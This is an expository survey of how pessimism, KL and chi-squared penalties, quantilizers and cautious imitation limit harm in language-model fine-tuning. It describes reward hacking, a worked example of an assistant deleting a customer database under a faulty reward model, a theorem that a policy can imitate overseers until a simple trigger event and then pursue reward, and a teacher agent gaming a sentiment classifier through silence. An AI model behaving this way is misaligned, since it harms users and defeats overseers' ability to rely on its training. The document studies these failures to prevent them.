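Answers that a developer commissions for fine-tuning suit this kind of inference better, since the writers usually follow shared guidelines. How much we can infer from them depends on the prompts. If an unconstrained writer would comply with 40% of requests for help with poisoning someone, ten such requests with no compliant answer favour a ban by 165 to 1. But if that writer would add advice on poisoning to perhaps one in a million answers to recipe requests, 10,000 such answers without it favour a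 ban by only 1.01 to 1. Even a very large collection of helpful answers to harmless questions is therefore almost no evidence that anything is forbidden.

These rates are invented, and a developer would need real ones. A pretrained model could perhaps provide them, as people crossing an empty floor provided the baseline for the obstacle experiment. But the model's rates would reflect everyone who wrote its training text, and may differ from those of the hired writers working without guidelines.

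Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, apply constraint learning to language agents, with a proof of concept in a text-based navigation game. Their method learns from good demonstrations and bad ones, such as a player drinking poison or a chatbot insulting a user. They describe the bad demonstrations as key, so the method doesn't rely on what demonstrators avoided.

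## Are the penalties used in language-model fine-tuning a form of pessimism?

The KL penalty discourages a language model from moving away from its reference model. This resembles the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning, because a response that the reference model rarely gives is probably also missing from the training data. But the penalty is too weak to keep a model away from responses that the data don't cover.

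### How a one-in-a-million response takes over

Preference training looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π_ref). If r(x,y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response starts with its reference probability, and training multiplies this by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

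Suppose the office assistant gets a ticket about a full disk. The reference model has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the customer database. The reward model scores the usual responses at 0. Its training data included no deletions, and it wrongly scores this one at 2. With β = 0.1, the weight of deletion is multiplied by exp(2/0.1) = exp(20), or about 485 million. This raises it from a millionth to 485, while the other responses together have a weight of about 1. The trained assistant therefore deletes the database in 99.8% of these tickets.

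The KL penalty doesn't prevent a policy from shifting to a very rare response that the reward model scores highly, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. If a policy moves all its probability to a one-in-a-million response, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.38 points, which is less than the 2 extra points the reward model gives that response. For a response a thousand times rarer, the penalty would be only 0.69 points larger, and the optimal policy would still give that response about a third of the probability.

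A larger β reduces the probability of deletion, to 2.2% with β = 0.2 and to 0.0055% with β = 0.5. But it also holds back real improvements. If the reference model gives a response 10% of the time and that response is worth half a point more than the others, its probability rises to 94% with β = 0.1, but only to 23% with β = 0.5.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model trains for a long time against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As a language model trained against a small reward model, the score it got from the small model kept rising, while its score from the large model rose at first and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. They also found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training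 early.

The deletion example is an extreme case of the same process. Fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model makes its largest errors on responses unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited labels don't necessarily solve this. A reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly must be wrong somewhere, and training makes it most accurate on the reference model's responses. As the language model changes, it produces more responses on which the reward model is less accurate.

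Their remedy is to retrain the reward model periodically on the same comparisons. Each comparison gets more weight if the current language model is more likely than the reference model to give those two responses. This beat standard methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But it can only reweight responses that are in the data, which probably doesn't include a one-in-a-million response.

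### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution above, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The method assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. DPO can therefore train π directly, by maximising the sum over all comparisons of

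ln σ( β ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β ln[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)] )

where a is the response that people preferred.

DPO has the same weakness as the KL penalty. If people prefer response a to response b 88% of the time, the difference in reward is 2. With β = 0.1, DPO fits this preference by raising the ratio of a's probability to b's to 485 million times its value in the reference model. The objective depends only on this ratio, so the probabilities of both responses can fall. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset and moves that probability to responses that nobody compared.

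Overoptimisation also appears in practice. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with DPO and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to the starting model's. This win rate rose during the first few passes over the data and then dropped significantly for every starting model. Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest didn't select the best version.

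### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Huang and colleagues replace most of the KL penalty with a much steeper one based on the *chi-squared divergence*. This divergence is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference model's responses, where z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). If a policy moves all its probability to a response that the reference model gives one time in a million, the divergence is about 500,000. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 50,000 points, compared with 1.38 under the KL penalty.

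The chi-squared divergence is useful because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. In the deletion example, the reward model is wrong by 2 on one response in a million, so its mean squared error on the reference model's responses is only 0.000004. For any other policy, the average error is at most

√(C × mean squared error)

where C is the average of z over that policy's responses, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. A policy that always deletes the database has a C of one million, so the bound is √(1,000,000 × 0.000004) = 2, which is exactly the error. A penalty on C is therefore a penalty on uncertainty about the reward, much like the margin in a lower confidence bound. The KL divergence doesn't have this property.

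The resulting algorithm, *chi-squared preference optimisation*, keeps a KL term so that the derivation of DPO still works. Its best policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β(z + ln z) + a constant

For large z, the logarithm is small compared with z, so the ratio grows roughly in proportion to the reward. In the deletion example, the usual responses keep a z of about 1, so z + ln z is about 1. For deletion, the sum must be 20 higher, at 21, which gives a z of about 18. The assistant therefore deletes the database in 18 tickets per million instead of 998,000. Changing DPO in this way takes one line of code, which replaces ln z with z + ln z.

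| β | Deletes under KL penalty | Deletes under chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0055% | 0.0004% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.0009% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.0018% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.02% |

The steeper penalty still lets the model adopt good responses that the reference model gives fairly often. With β = 0.1, the probability of a response worth 2 points more than the others rises from 10% in the reference model to over 99.9%.

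Huang and colleagues prove that this algorithm needs only single-policy coverage. For any other policy with coverage C, the policy learned from n comparisons falls short by at most on the order of √(C/n), times factors that depend on the size of the model class and the range of rewards. Guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every policy it might learn.

The guarantee holds only if the reference model produced the responses in the data, the model class contains the best penalised policy, and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. To get the √(C/n) rate, the developer also has to choose β to suit C, which is unknown. The factor for the range of rewards, R, is e^(2R), which is about 55 when R is 2 and 485 million when R is 10. Huang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee based on single-policy coverage if preferences can be circular, with a preferred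 to b, b to c and c to a.

Their main example resembles the two worlds with the same record. The reference model gives a reliable response worth 0.5 half the time and worthless responses almost all the rest of the time. It also gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If neither appears and the learner guesses wrong about which is valuable, DPO with β = 0.032 gives the worthless rare response more than 99.9% of the time, while the chi-squared method gives it 0.8% of the time. A larger β improves DPO, but even with the best value, its responses are worth about 0.03 less on average than the reliable response. The gap for the chi-squared method is 0.004.

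Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarise posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with baseline summaries. At a standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass over the data), the chi-squared method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%. After four passes with the same β, the figures were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The chi-squared penalty therefore made little difference at the standard setting but a very large difference when the model was overtrained.

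Even so, the penalty is a limited kind of pessimism. A pessimistic value learner ranks an untried action below the alternatives. With the penalty, the default is the reference model's behaviour, and the assistant in the example is 18 times more likely to delete the database than it was before training. Over ten million such tickets, it would delete the database about 180 times instead of 10.

### When the reference model didn't write the data

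Huang and colleagues use the reference model's probabilities to judge what the data cover, but developers often train on responses from other models. Barla and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. A response that the reference model often produces can therefore be absent from the data, and the penalty then barely discourages it.

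Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, doesn't need to know where the responses came from. It works in three steps:

1. Split the comparisons into a few separate parts and train a DPO model on each.
2. Rescale the models' probabilities so that the models are comparable on the recorded responses.
3. Give each response a probability in proportion to the lowest of its rescaled probabilities.

If one model deletes the database in 99.8% of tickets and two others do so once in a million, the combined system does so about once in a million. If all the models overrate deletion, the combined system does too. This could happen because they all start from the same reference model and their training data contains no deletions.

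The system draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability that falls as the other models disagree more. If it rejects the response, it draws again. This takes longest when the models have no likely answer in common, and Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could then say it doesn't know. That would make it more cautious than the reference model, which always answers.

The main comparisons used a faster version that combines the models one token at a time. With Llama, it beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for the chi-squared method and 69.7% for DPO with an added imitation term. With Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three models were enough to stop the win rate from dropping. For the 7-billion-parameter models, adding more made results worse because each model had less data.

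The theory is much weaker than these results. The guarantee needs only single-policy coverage, but it holds only when the learner stores each prompt and response separately. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses, which for text is so large that the bound is uninformative. The method also produces a way of sampling from several models, rather than a single model that a developer could train further.

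Developers can apply the same idea to rewards by training several reward models and using the lowest score for each response. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, object that these ensembles take a lot of computation and lack theoretical guarantees. They instead build pessimism into a single reward model. Among the reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, their method favours those under which the best policy has only a small advantage over a baseline policy. This lowers the scores of responses that the baseline policy rarely gives.

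Chen and colleagues eliminate the reward model, as DPO does, which turns this pessimism into an imitation term that raises the probability of the baseline policy's responses. If the baseline represents the data, the model imitates recorded responses as well as training on the comparisons. But Huang and colleagues show that adding imitation to DPO can still fail under single-policy coverage unless the model class satisfies a convexity condition that they consider unrealistic for language models.

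### Learning values for text

The methods so far treat a whole response as one action. Other methods estimate a value for each token, which suits conversations where an early question becomes useful several turns later. In 2022, Snell and colleagues introduced *implicit language Q-learning*, which adapts IQL to text. It learns token values with the expectile loss and adds the penalty from CQL. When generating text, it multiplies each token's probability under an imitation model by IQL's weight, exp(b(Q − V)), and rescales the results.

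This applies the exponential form of the KL solution to single tokens, so a token with an overestimated value could get most of the probability in the same way. The CQL term makes this less likely by pushing down the values of tokens that the data lack. For text, this term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss with the values as the token scores, so imitation and conservative value estimation are very similar here.

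*Q-SFT*, which Hong, Dragan and Levine proposed in 2024, brings them closer still by storing the values in the language model's own token probabilities. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1. When a recorded token has a value of 0.5, training assigns it a target probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. If the token appears 90% of the time in that context, its learned probability is about 0.45. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an average value of 0.5, a token that never appears in that context gets about 0.000005. Both methods penalise tokens for being rare in the data, whether or not they lead to harm.

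### How a baseline can produce pessimism

Developers train reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. Generating the attempts is slow, so the model often trains on attempts from an older copy of itself. This *off-policy* training raises the same problem as offline learning. Two papers from 2026 argue that some methods for this setting are more pessimistic than they appear.

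Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study an update that changes the model in the direction

average over recorded responses of (R − b) × ∇ln π(y|x)

where R is the reward minus the KL charge, and ∇ln π(y|x) is the change to the model's weights that makes response y more likely. The *baseline* b is usually the average of R for that prompt, so the update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Lowering the baseline by a constant δ gives

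new update = old update + δ × average of ∇ln π(y|x)

The added term is the update for imitation. It makes every recorded response more likely, whatever its reward.

Suppose four recorded responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, ignoring the KL charge. With the average reward as the baseline, their weights in the update are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline by δ = 0.1 changes the weights to 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4. These add up to 0.4 instead of 0, so the update has a net push towards the recorded responses. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this push tends to lower the probability of responses that aren't in the data.

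The shift has no such effect when the current model generates the responses. In that case, the average of ∇ln π(y|x) is the sum of π × ∇ln π over all responses. This equals the sum of ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Cao and colleagues prove that a suitable shift, which shrinks as the data grows, reduces the requirement from all-policy to single-policy coverage. Under certain conditions, the update is equivalent to a game in which an opponent chooses the worst reward function consistent with the data. The proof requires the model class to contain certain blends of any two of its policies, a condition much like the convexity condition for DPO with imitation. The theory also assumes that each action has a fixed result, which is true of adding a token to a text but not of running a command whose output depends partly on chance.

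Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, reach a similar conclusion for a different objective. Let z now be the ratio of the new model's probability to the older copy's, and let A be the reward minus the baseline. Their objective is the average over the older copy's responses of

A × ln π(y|x) − (β/2) × (ln z)²

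The best policy satisfies, for every response,

ln z + τz = A/β

where τ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 0 this is the KL solution, in which z grows exponentially. With τ = 1 it is the equation for chi-squared preference optimisation. If τ is negative, the policy favours high-scoring responses even more strongly than the KL solution does.

A short calculation shows how the baseline determines τ. Average both sides of the equation over the older copy's responses. The average of z is 1, and the average of ln z is −KL(π_old‖π), so

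τ = (average of A)/β + KL(π_old‖π)

Sakhi and colleagues propose setting the baseline to the average reward minus β. The average of A is then β, and because the KL divergence is never negative, τ is at least 1.

In the deletion example, with the older copy as the reference model, the KL solution corresponds to a baseline of about 0.62, while their rule sets it at −0.1. With the same rewards and β, this reduction of about 0.72 points lowers the probability of deletion from 99.8% to about 0.002%.

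Sakhi and colleagues compared this rule with OAPL, an existing method whose baseline comes from the KL solution. With few attempts per problem, OAPL's estimate of this baseline makes τ negative. They show that a different setting, which OAPL's developers had already found to work better in practice, brings the baseline closer to the average reward. They also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three values of β and with attempts that were 32, 128 or 256 training steps old. Their rule remained stable throughout, while OAPL's performance collapsed when β was small and became unstable on older attempts.

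These results support pessimism as a way to avoid overreacting to a few old samples. They are weaker evidence about preventing harm, because the answer to a mathematics problem can be checked, whereas a reward model that overrates deleting a database is wrong about the goal itself.

### Conservative training followed by more training

Developers may train a model cautiously on a fixed dataset and then continue with live feedback. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution in the first stage can make the second stage worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

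Their measure of hacking compares the reward models' score with the share of correct answers, each relative to its starting level, and adds up the gap whenever the score is higher. The total was 31.1 with β = 0.310, 43.0 with β = 1.000 and 145.8 with β = 2.379, so the most conservative first stage led to the most hacking.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β narrows the range of a model's responses, and that the reward models disagree more about these responses and are therefore easier to exploit. Disagreement rose with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the variety of the responses, measured as entropy, was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's derivation also shows entropy rising with β, while the explanation depends on it falling.

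The main result is weak too. The study compares only three settings and doesn't report how much the totals vary between runs. Three numbers in random order have a one-in-six chance of increasing from first to last. The penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the two stages' effects can't be separated. The reward models' score was behind for most of the training, and with the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million. The total excludes all these negative values. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more settings, models and tasks.

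Their warning is still plausible, because offline guarantees cover only the model produced by the first stage. In the second stage of this study, the model trained on the average of the three reward models' scores, with no penalty for disagreement among them. The new reward was therefore not pessimistic, even if the model had learned some caution from the fixed data.

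## Can staying close to an imitation of trusted people rule out what they never did?

An assistant that stays close enough to how trusted administrators behave will avoid whatever they would never do, as long as the developer knows exactly how likely they are to take each action. In practice, a model trained to imitate people from a finite record gives a small probability to some actions they would never take. Further training for reward can then make these actions common.

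### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a method by Jessica Taylor, then at the institute, for improving on people's behaviour while limiting the added risk. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base policy*, such as the administrators' own behaviour. It ranks the possible actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. When q is 100%, the quantilizer simply imitates the base policy.

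No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If D(a) is the base policy's probability for an action and Q(a) is the quantilizer's, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average cost under D

The bound holds even for harms that nobody has written down. If the administrators delete the customer database in one session in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% deletes it in at most one session in 10,000, even if a faulty reward model ranks deletion first. An action that the base policy never takes keeps a probability of zero.

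A quantilizer can still improve a lot on its base policy. The administrators in the earlier ticket example check their work in 10% of sessions and earn 4.6 on average. With q = 10%, the assistant checks nearly every time and earns about 10, while rare disasters become at most ten times as common. Lowering q to 1% would earn nothing more here and would raise that limit to 100 times.

A limit on KL divergence is much looser. A quantilizer's divergence from its base policy is at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms) when q = 1%. But a policy restricted only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats could make the one-in-a-million deletion happen in about 38% of sessions.

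*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other policy has a better guarantee when the hidden cost could fall on any action. An opponent could put all the cost on the action whose frequency the policy has raised most relative to the base. If actions are continuous, each action has a base probability of zero, so a policy that always picks one action could do unlimited harm. Carey notes that this includes methods that choose one action by weighing reward against imitation, as TD3+BC does.

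The guarantee is weak for common faults. Suppose the administrators skip the backup in 1% of sessions, and skipping it saves time. A quantilizer with q = 1% can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so it could skip the backup in every session. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* explains that if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits, only pure imitation has a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop the beneficial actions. If hidden losses have a known limit, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

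The bound also applies only to a single draw by the quantilizer. Suppose deleting the database takes three steps, and the administrators take each with an independent probability of 1%, so all three happen in one session in a million. An assistant that quantilizes each step separately with q = 1% could take all three steps every time. To keep the probability of deletion to at most one in 10,000, it has to quantilize over whole sessions.

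Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest reward. In each task, the reward left out part of what the designer wanted. A one-legged robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward when the real goal was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which exploited the reward in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

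Taylor et al. (2016) see the choice of base policy as the main difficulty. Random actions from it must be safe, but the top 1% must be good enough to solve the task. Skilled people's behaviour may meet both conditions, but Carey points out that the quantilizers in the experiments had only samples of that behaviour, not its actual probabilities.

### Why a careful imitator keeps unlikely possibilities open

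In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) ask what a KL limit guarantees when the base policy is a learned imitation. They study an idealised imitator that considers every program that could be generating the demonstrators' behaviour. It first gives shorter programs more weight, then adjusts each program's weight by how well it predicts the recorded behaviour. No computer can run this procedure, known as *Solomonoff induction*, but researchers use it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

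Suppose two programs predict what the administrators will do. One describes their real behaviour. The other makes the same predictions until 1 January 2027 and then does whatever earns the most reward, which may include deleting the database if the reward is faulty. Data logged before that date can't change the ratio between the programs' weights, just as the log couldn't distinguish the two worlds with the same record.

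If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, the second program starts with 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first program's weight. It still has that share on New Year's Day, however many sessions the imitator has seen. The same instruction could be added to every program the imitator considers, so the switching versions together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight.

If the developer knew the administrators' exact behaviour, deletion would have zero probability and any policy that allowed it would have an infinite KL divergence from that behaviour. With the imitator as the base, the divergence is only about 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. This penalty applies once, however long the assistant continues to receive reward afterwards.

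### The theorem

Let U be the reward function, and let E be an event that happens for the first time at time t. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that is expected to earn more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(u) bits

Here ξ is the imitator, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The number u encodes the target v, and d is a constant that doesn't depend on the reward, the event or the target. The divergence covers everything the policy does from time t onwards. The proof has four steps:

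1. Take any program that the imitator considers and add an instruction to behave as before until E happens, then choose actions that earn more than v.
2. This instruction adds at most d + K(U) + K(E) + K(u) bits, which limits how much less weight the new program starts with.
3. Both versions predict the same behaviour until E happens, so the record leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged.
4. Once E has happened, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least this share of its probability, and a behaviour with that share has a limited KL divergence.

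An assistant can easily wait for an event that has never happened before, because some, such as "the millionth step", are very simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The assistant could therefore imitate the administrators until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then change its behaviour.

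The theorem doesn't establish that training will find this policy, or that the policy will be harmful. It is harmful only if the reward function is wrong about something important. The constant d could also be large enough that a small KL budget would rule the policy out. But more demonstrations don't necessarily make the KL limit safer, because they can't rule out a switch that hasn't happened yet.

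Quantilizers have a milder version of the same problem. If the imitator gives deletion a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer with q = 1% that chooses whole sessions deletes the database in at most one session in 10,000. But this limit is proportional to the imitator's probability of deletion, so it is above zero even if the administrators would never delete anything.

### The teacher that learned to say nothing

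Cohen and colleagues tested parts of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. The base model, with no further training, wrote the student's side of each 256-token conversation. The agent wrote the teacher's side by adjusting the same model's token probabilities, and it earned more reward when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive.

The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but a small penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network.

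The agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 10 nats, it used almost all of it moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

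A budget of 10 nats can turn something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 into something that happens every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had said, "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. They couldn't measure this directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities of what real teachers would do.

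They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the first of the two.

| Comparison | First is better | First is more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total budget the same, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The average divergence per token fell, but the behaviour was no closer to normal. A developer who tracks only this average could miss a lasting change in behaviour.

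The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can diverge from an imitator once to start a simple pattern, then continue that pattern with little further divergence. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test another part of the theory. In the theorem, the reward-seeking policy is simple because a short program can compute it from the reward function, whereas silence is simple whatever the reward is. They add that current models and training methods are too weak to show the full failure.

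### Imitators that are too confident

Real neural networks may predict a narrower range of actions than the ideal imitator would. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. The networks predicted an average action and a spread around it. In states far from the demonstrations, the spread should have been wide, but it shrank almost to zero.

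A narrow spread makes the KL penalty very strong. For these policies, part of the penalty is the squared distance between the two average actions, divided by twice the square of the imitator's spread. If the averages are 1 apart, this part is 2 nats with a spread of 0.5 and 5,000 nats with a spread of 0.01. The penalty then keeps the robot close to the imitator's guess in the states where that guess is worst, which made learning slow and unstable.

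Rudner and colleagues solved this with an imitator that becomes less certain in states further from the demonstrations, and the robots learned much better. The drawback for preventing harm is that an uncertain imitator leaves the assistant free to choose a bad action in an unfamiliar state, although an overconfident imitator can also hold the assistant to a bad action there.

### Asking for help where plausible models disagree

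Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests an action from the demonstrator.

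Suppose there are two plausible models of what administrators do about a full disk. The first has 90% of the weight and the second has 10%.

| | Archive | Compress | Delete database | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Ordinary imitator | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The ordinary imitator averages the two models, so it gives deletion a 2% chance, which later training could increase. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion zero probability because one plausible model does. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator can therefore never delete the database.

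If the set of plausible models includes the true model of the administrators, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the real administrators. Cohen and colleagues describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

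A setting α determines which models count as plausible. A model stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial weight. If w is 1% and the designer wants 99% confidence, α can be at most 0.0001.

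They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. Let θ be its probability of asking at a given step, and let A be the number of possible actions. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite, so θ can't stay above any fixed level forever. But with three actions and the values above, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁵, which is too large to be useful in practice.

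The imitator asked far less in a small simulation, where it had to learn which restaurants a travel agent would recommend to three demanding clients. It considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But the true model was among those it considered, and each recommendation was only four yes-or-no choices.

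### Obstacles to building it

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic. The designer has to choose α without knowing how much weight the true model has. The imitator may discard the true model if α is too high, and if α is too low, it keeps so many models that it constantly queries the demonstrator.

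Frequent questions are a bigger problem in text, because every token is a separate action. If the imitator asked with a probability of only 1% at each token, it would ask at least once in more than 99% of 500-token answers. Asking about whole answers would avoid this, but the plausible models would then have to agree on the probability of long pieces of text.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models could stand in for the plausible set. But they are reluctant to rely on such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. PEPO already combines DPO models in a similar way, but it always gives an answer, even when the pessimistic imitator would ask for help.

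### Going beyond what people would do

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, one reader raised a different objection, that the approach works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that a reward learned from past cases may not extend to new ones any better than a model of normal behaviour does. The first reader answered that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, but they expect decently superhuman performance to remain possible.

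In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to remove this limit. Their agent maximises reward most of the time without imitating anyone. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, a large negative number. After a long period of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the value of its best plan falls to −1 or below.

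With L = 1,000, a plan that would otherwise earn the maximum reward reaches this threshold if the agent sees a 0.2% chance that it leads permanently to the worst reward. The mentors need to know a safe action but don't have to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that it won't cause any event with a simple enough description unless a mentor has caused it first.

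To learn what the mentors know, the agent also hands over control at random, less and less often as time passes. The decline is slow under the schedule used in the proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, these random periods alone would put mentors in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 26% around the billionth. The agent also relies on the same kind of uncomputable predictor as the theorem about KL limits.

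The guarantee's protection depends on how the event is described. Administrators who act as mentors will often run DROP TABLE on scratch tables, so the agent can run it too. Protecting the customer database requires a more specific event, such as dropping the customer table, but the guarantee gets weaker as the description gets longer.

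## What does a language model learn about harm from safe answers alone?

A language model trained only on safe answers learns to give those answers more often. The data contain no harmful answers, so the change in the probability of a harmful answer depends mainly on what the model learned earlier. That probability often hardly changes, and sometimes it rises.

### How one answer moves the others

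Supervised fine-tuning minimises −ln π(y|x), where y is the recorded answer to prompt x. No other answer appears in this formula. But probabilities add up to 1, so when the recorded answer becomes more likely, others must become less likely.

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to three answers to a ticket about a full disk. The recorded answer deletes the folder /data/old. The second deletes /data, which holds the customer database, and the third asks an administrator for help. If the model kept a separate score for each answer, one gradient step of size 1 would raise the recorded answer to 58% and lower the other two to 21% each. The dangerous command and the request for help would fall by the same amount because neither is in the data.

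A language model computes the scores of all possible next tokens from one shared list of numbers, its *hidden state*, instead of storing each score separately. The model produces the hidden state from the prompt. Each token has its own list, and its score is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. In this simplified example, each answer is a single token. The recorded command has the numbers (1, 0), the dangerous command has (0.9, 0.1) because the two look alike, and the request for help has (0, 1). If the gradient step changes only the hidden state, the probability of the recorded command rises to 41.5% and that of the dangerous command to 38.6%, while that of the request for help falls to 19.9%. With further training, the probability of the dangerous command peaks at about 42% before it starts to fall.

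*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* measured this effect in a real model. 

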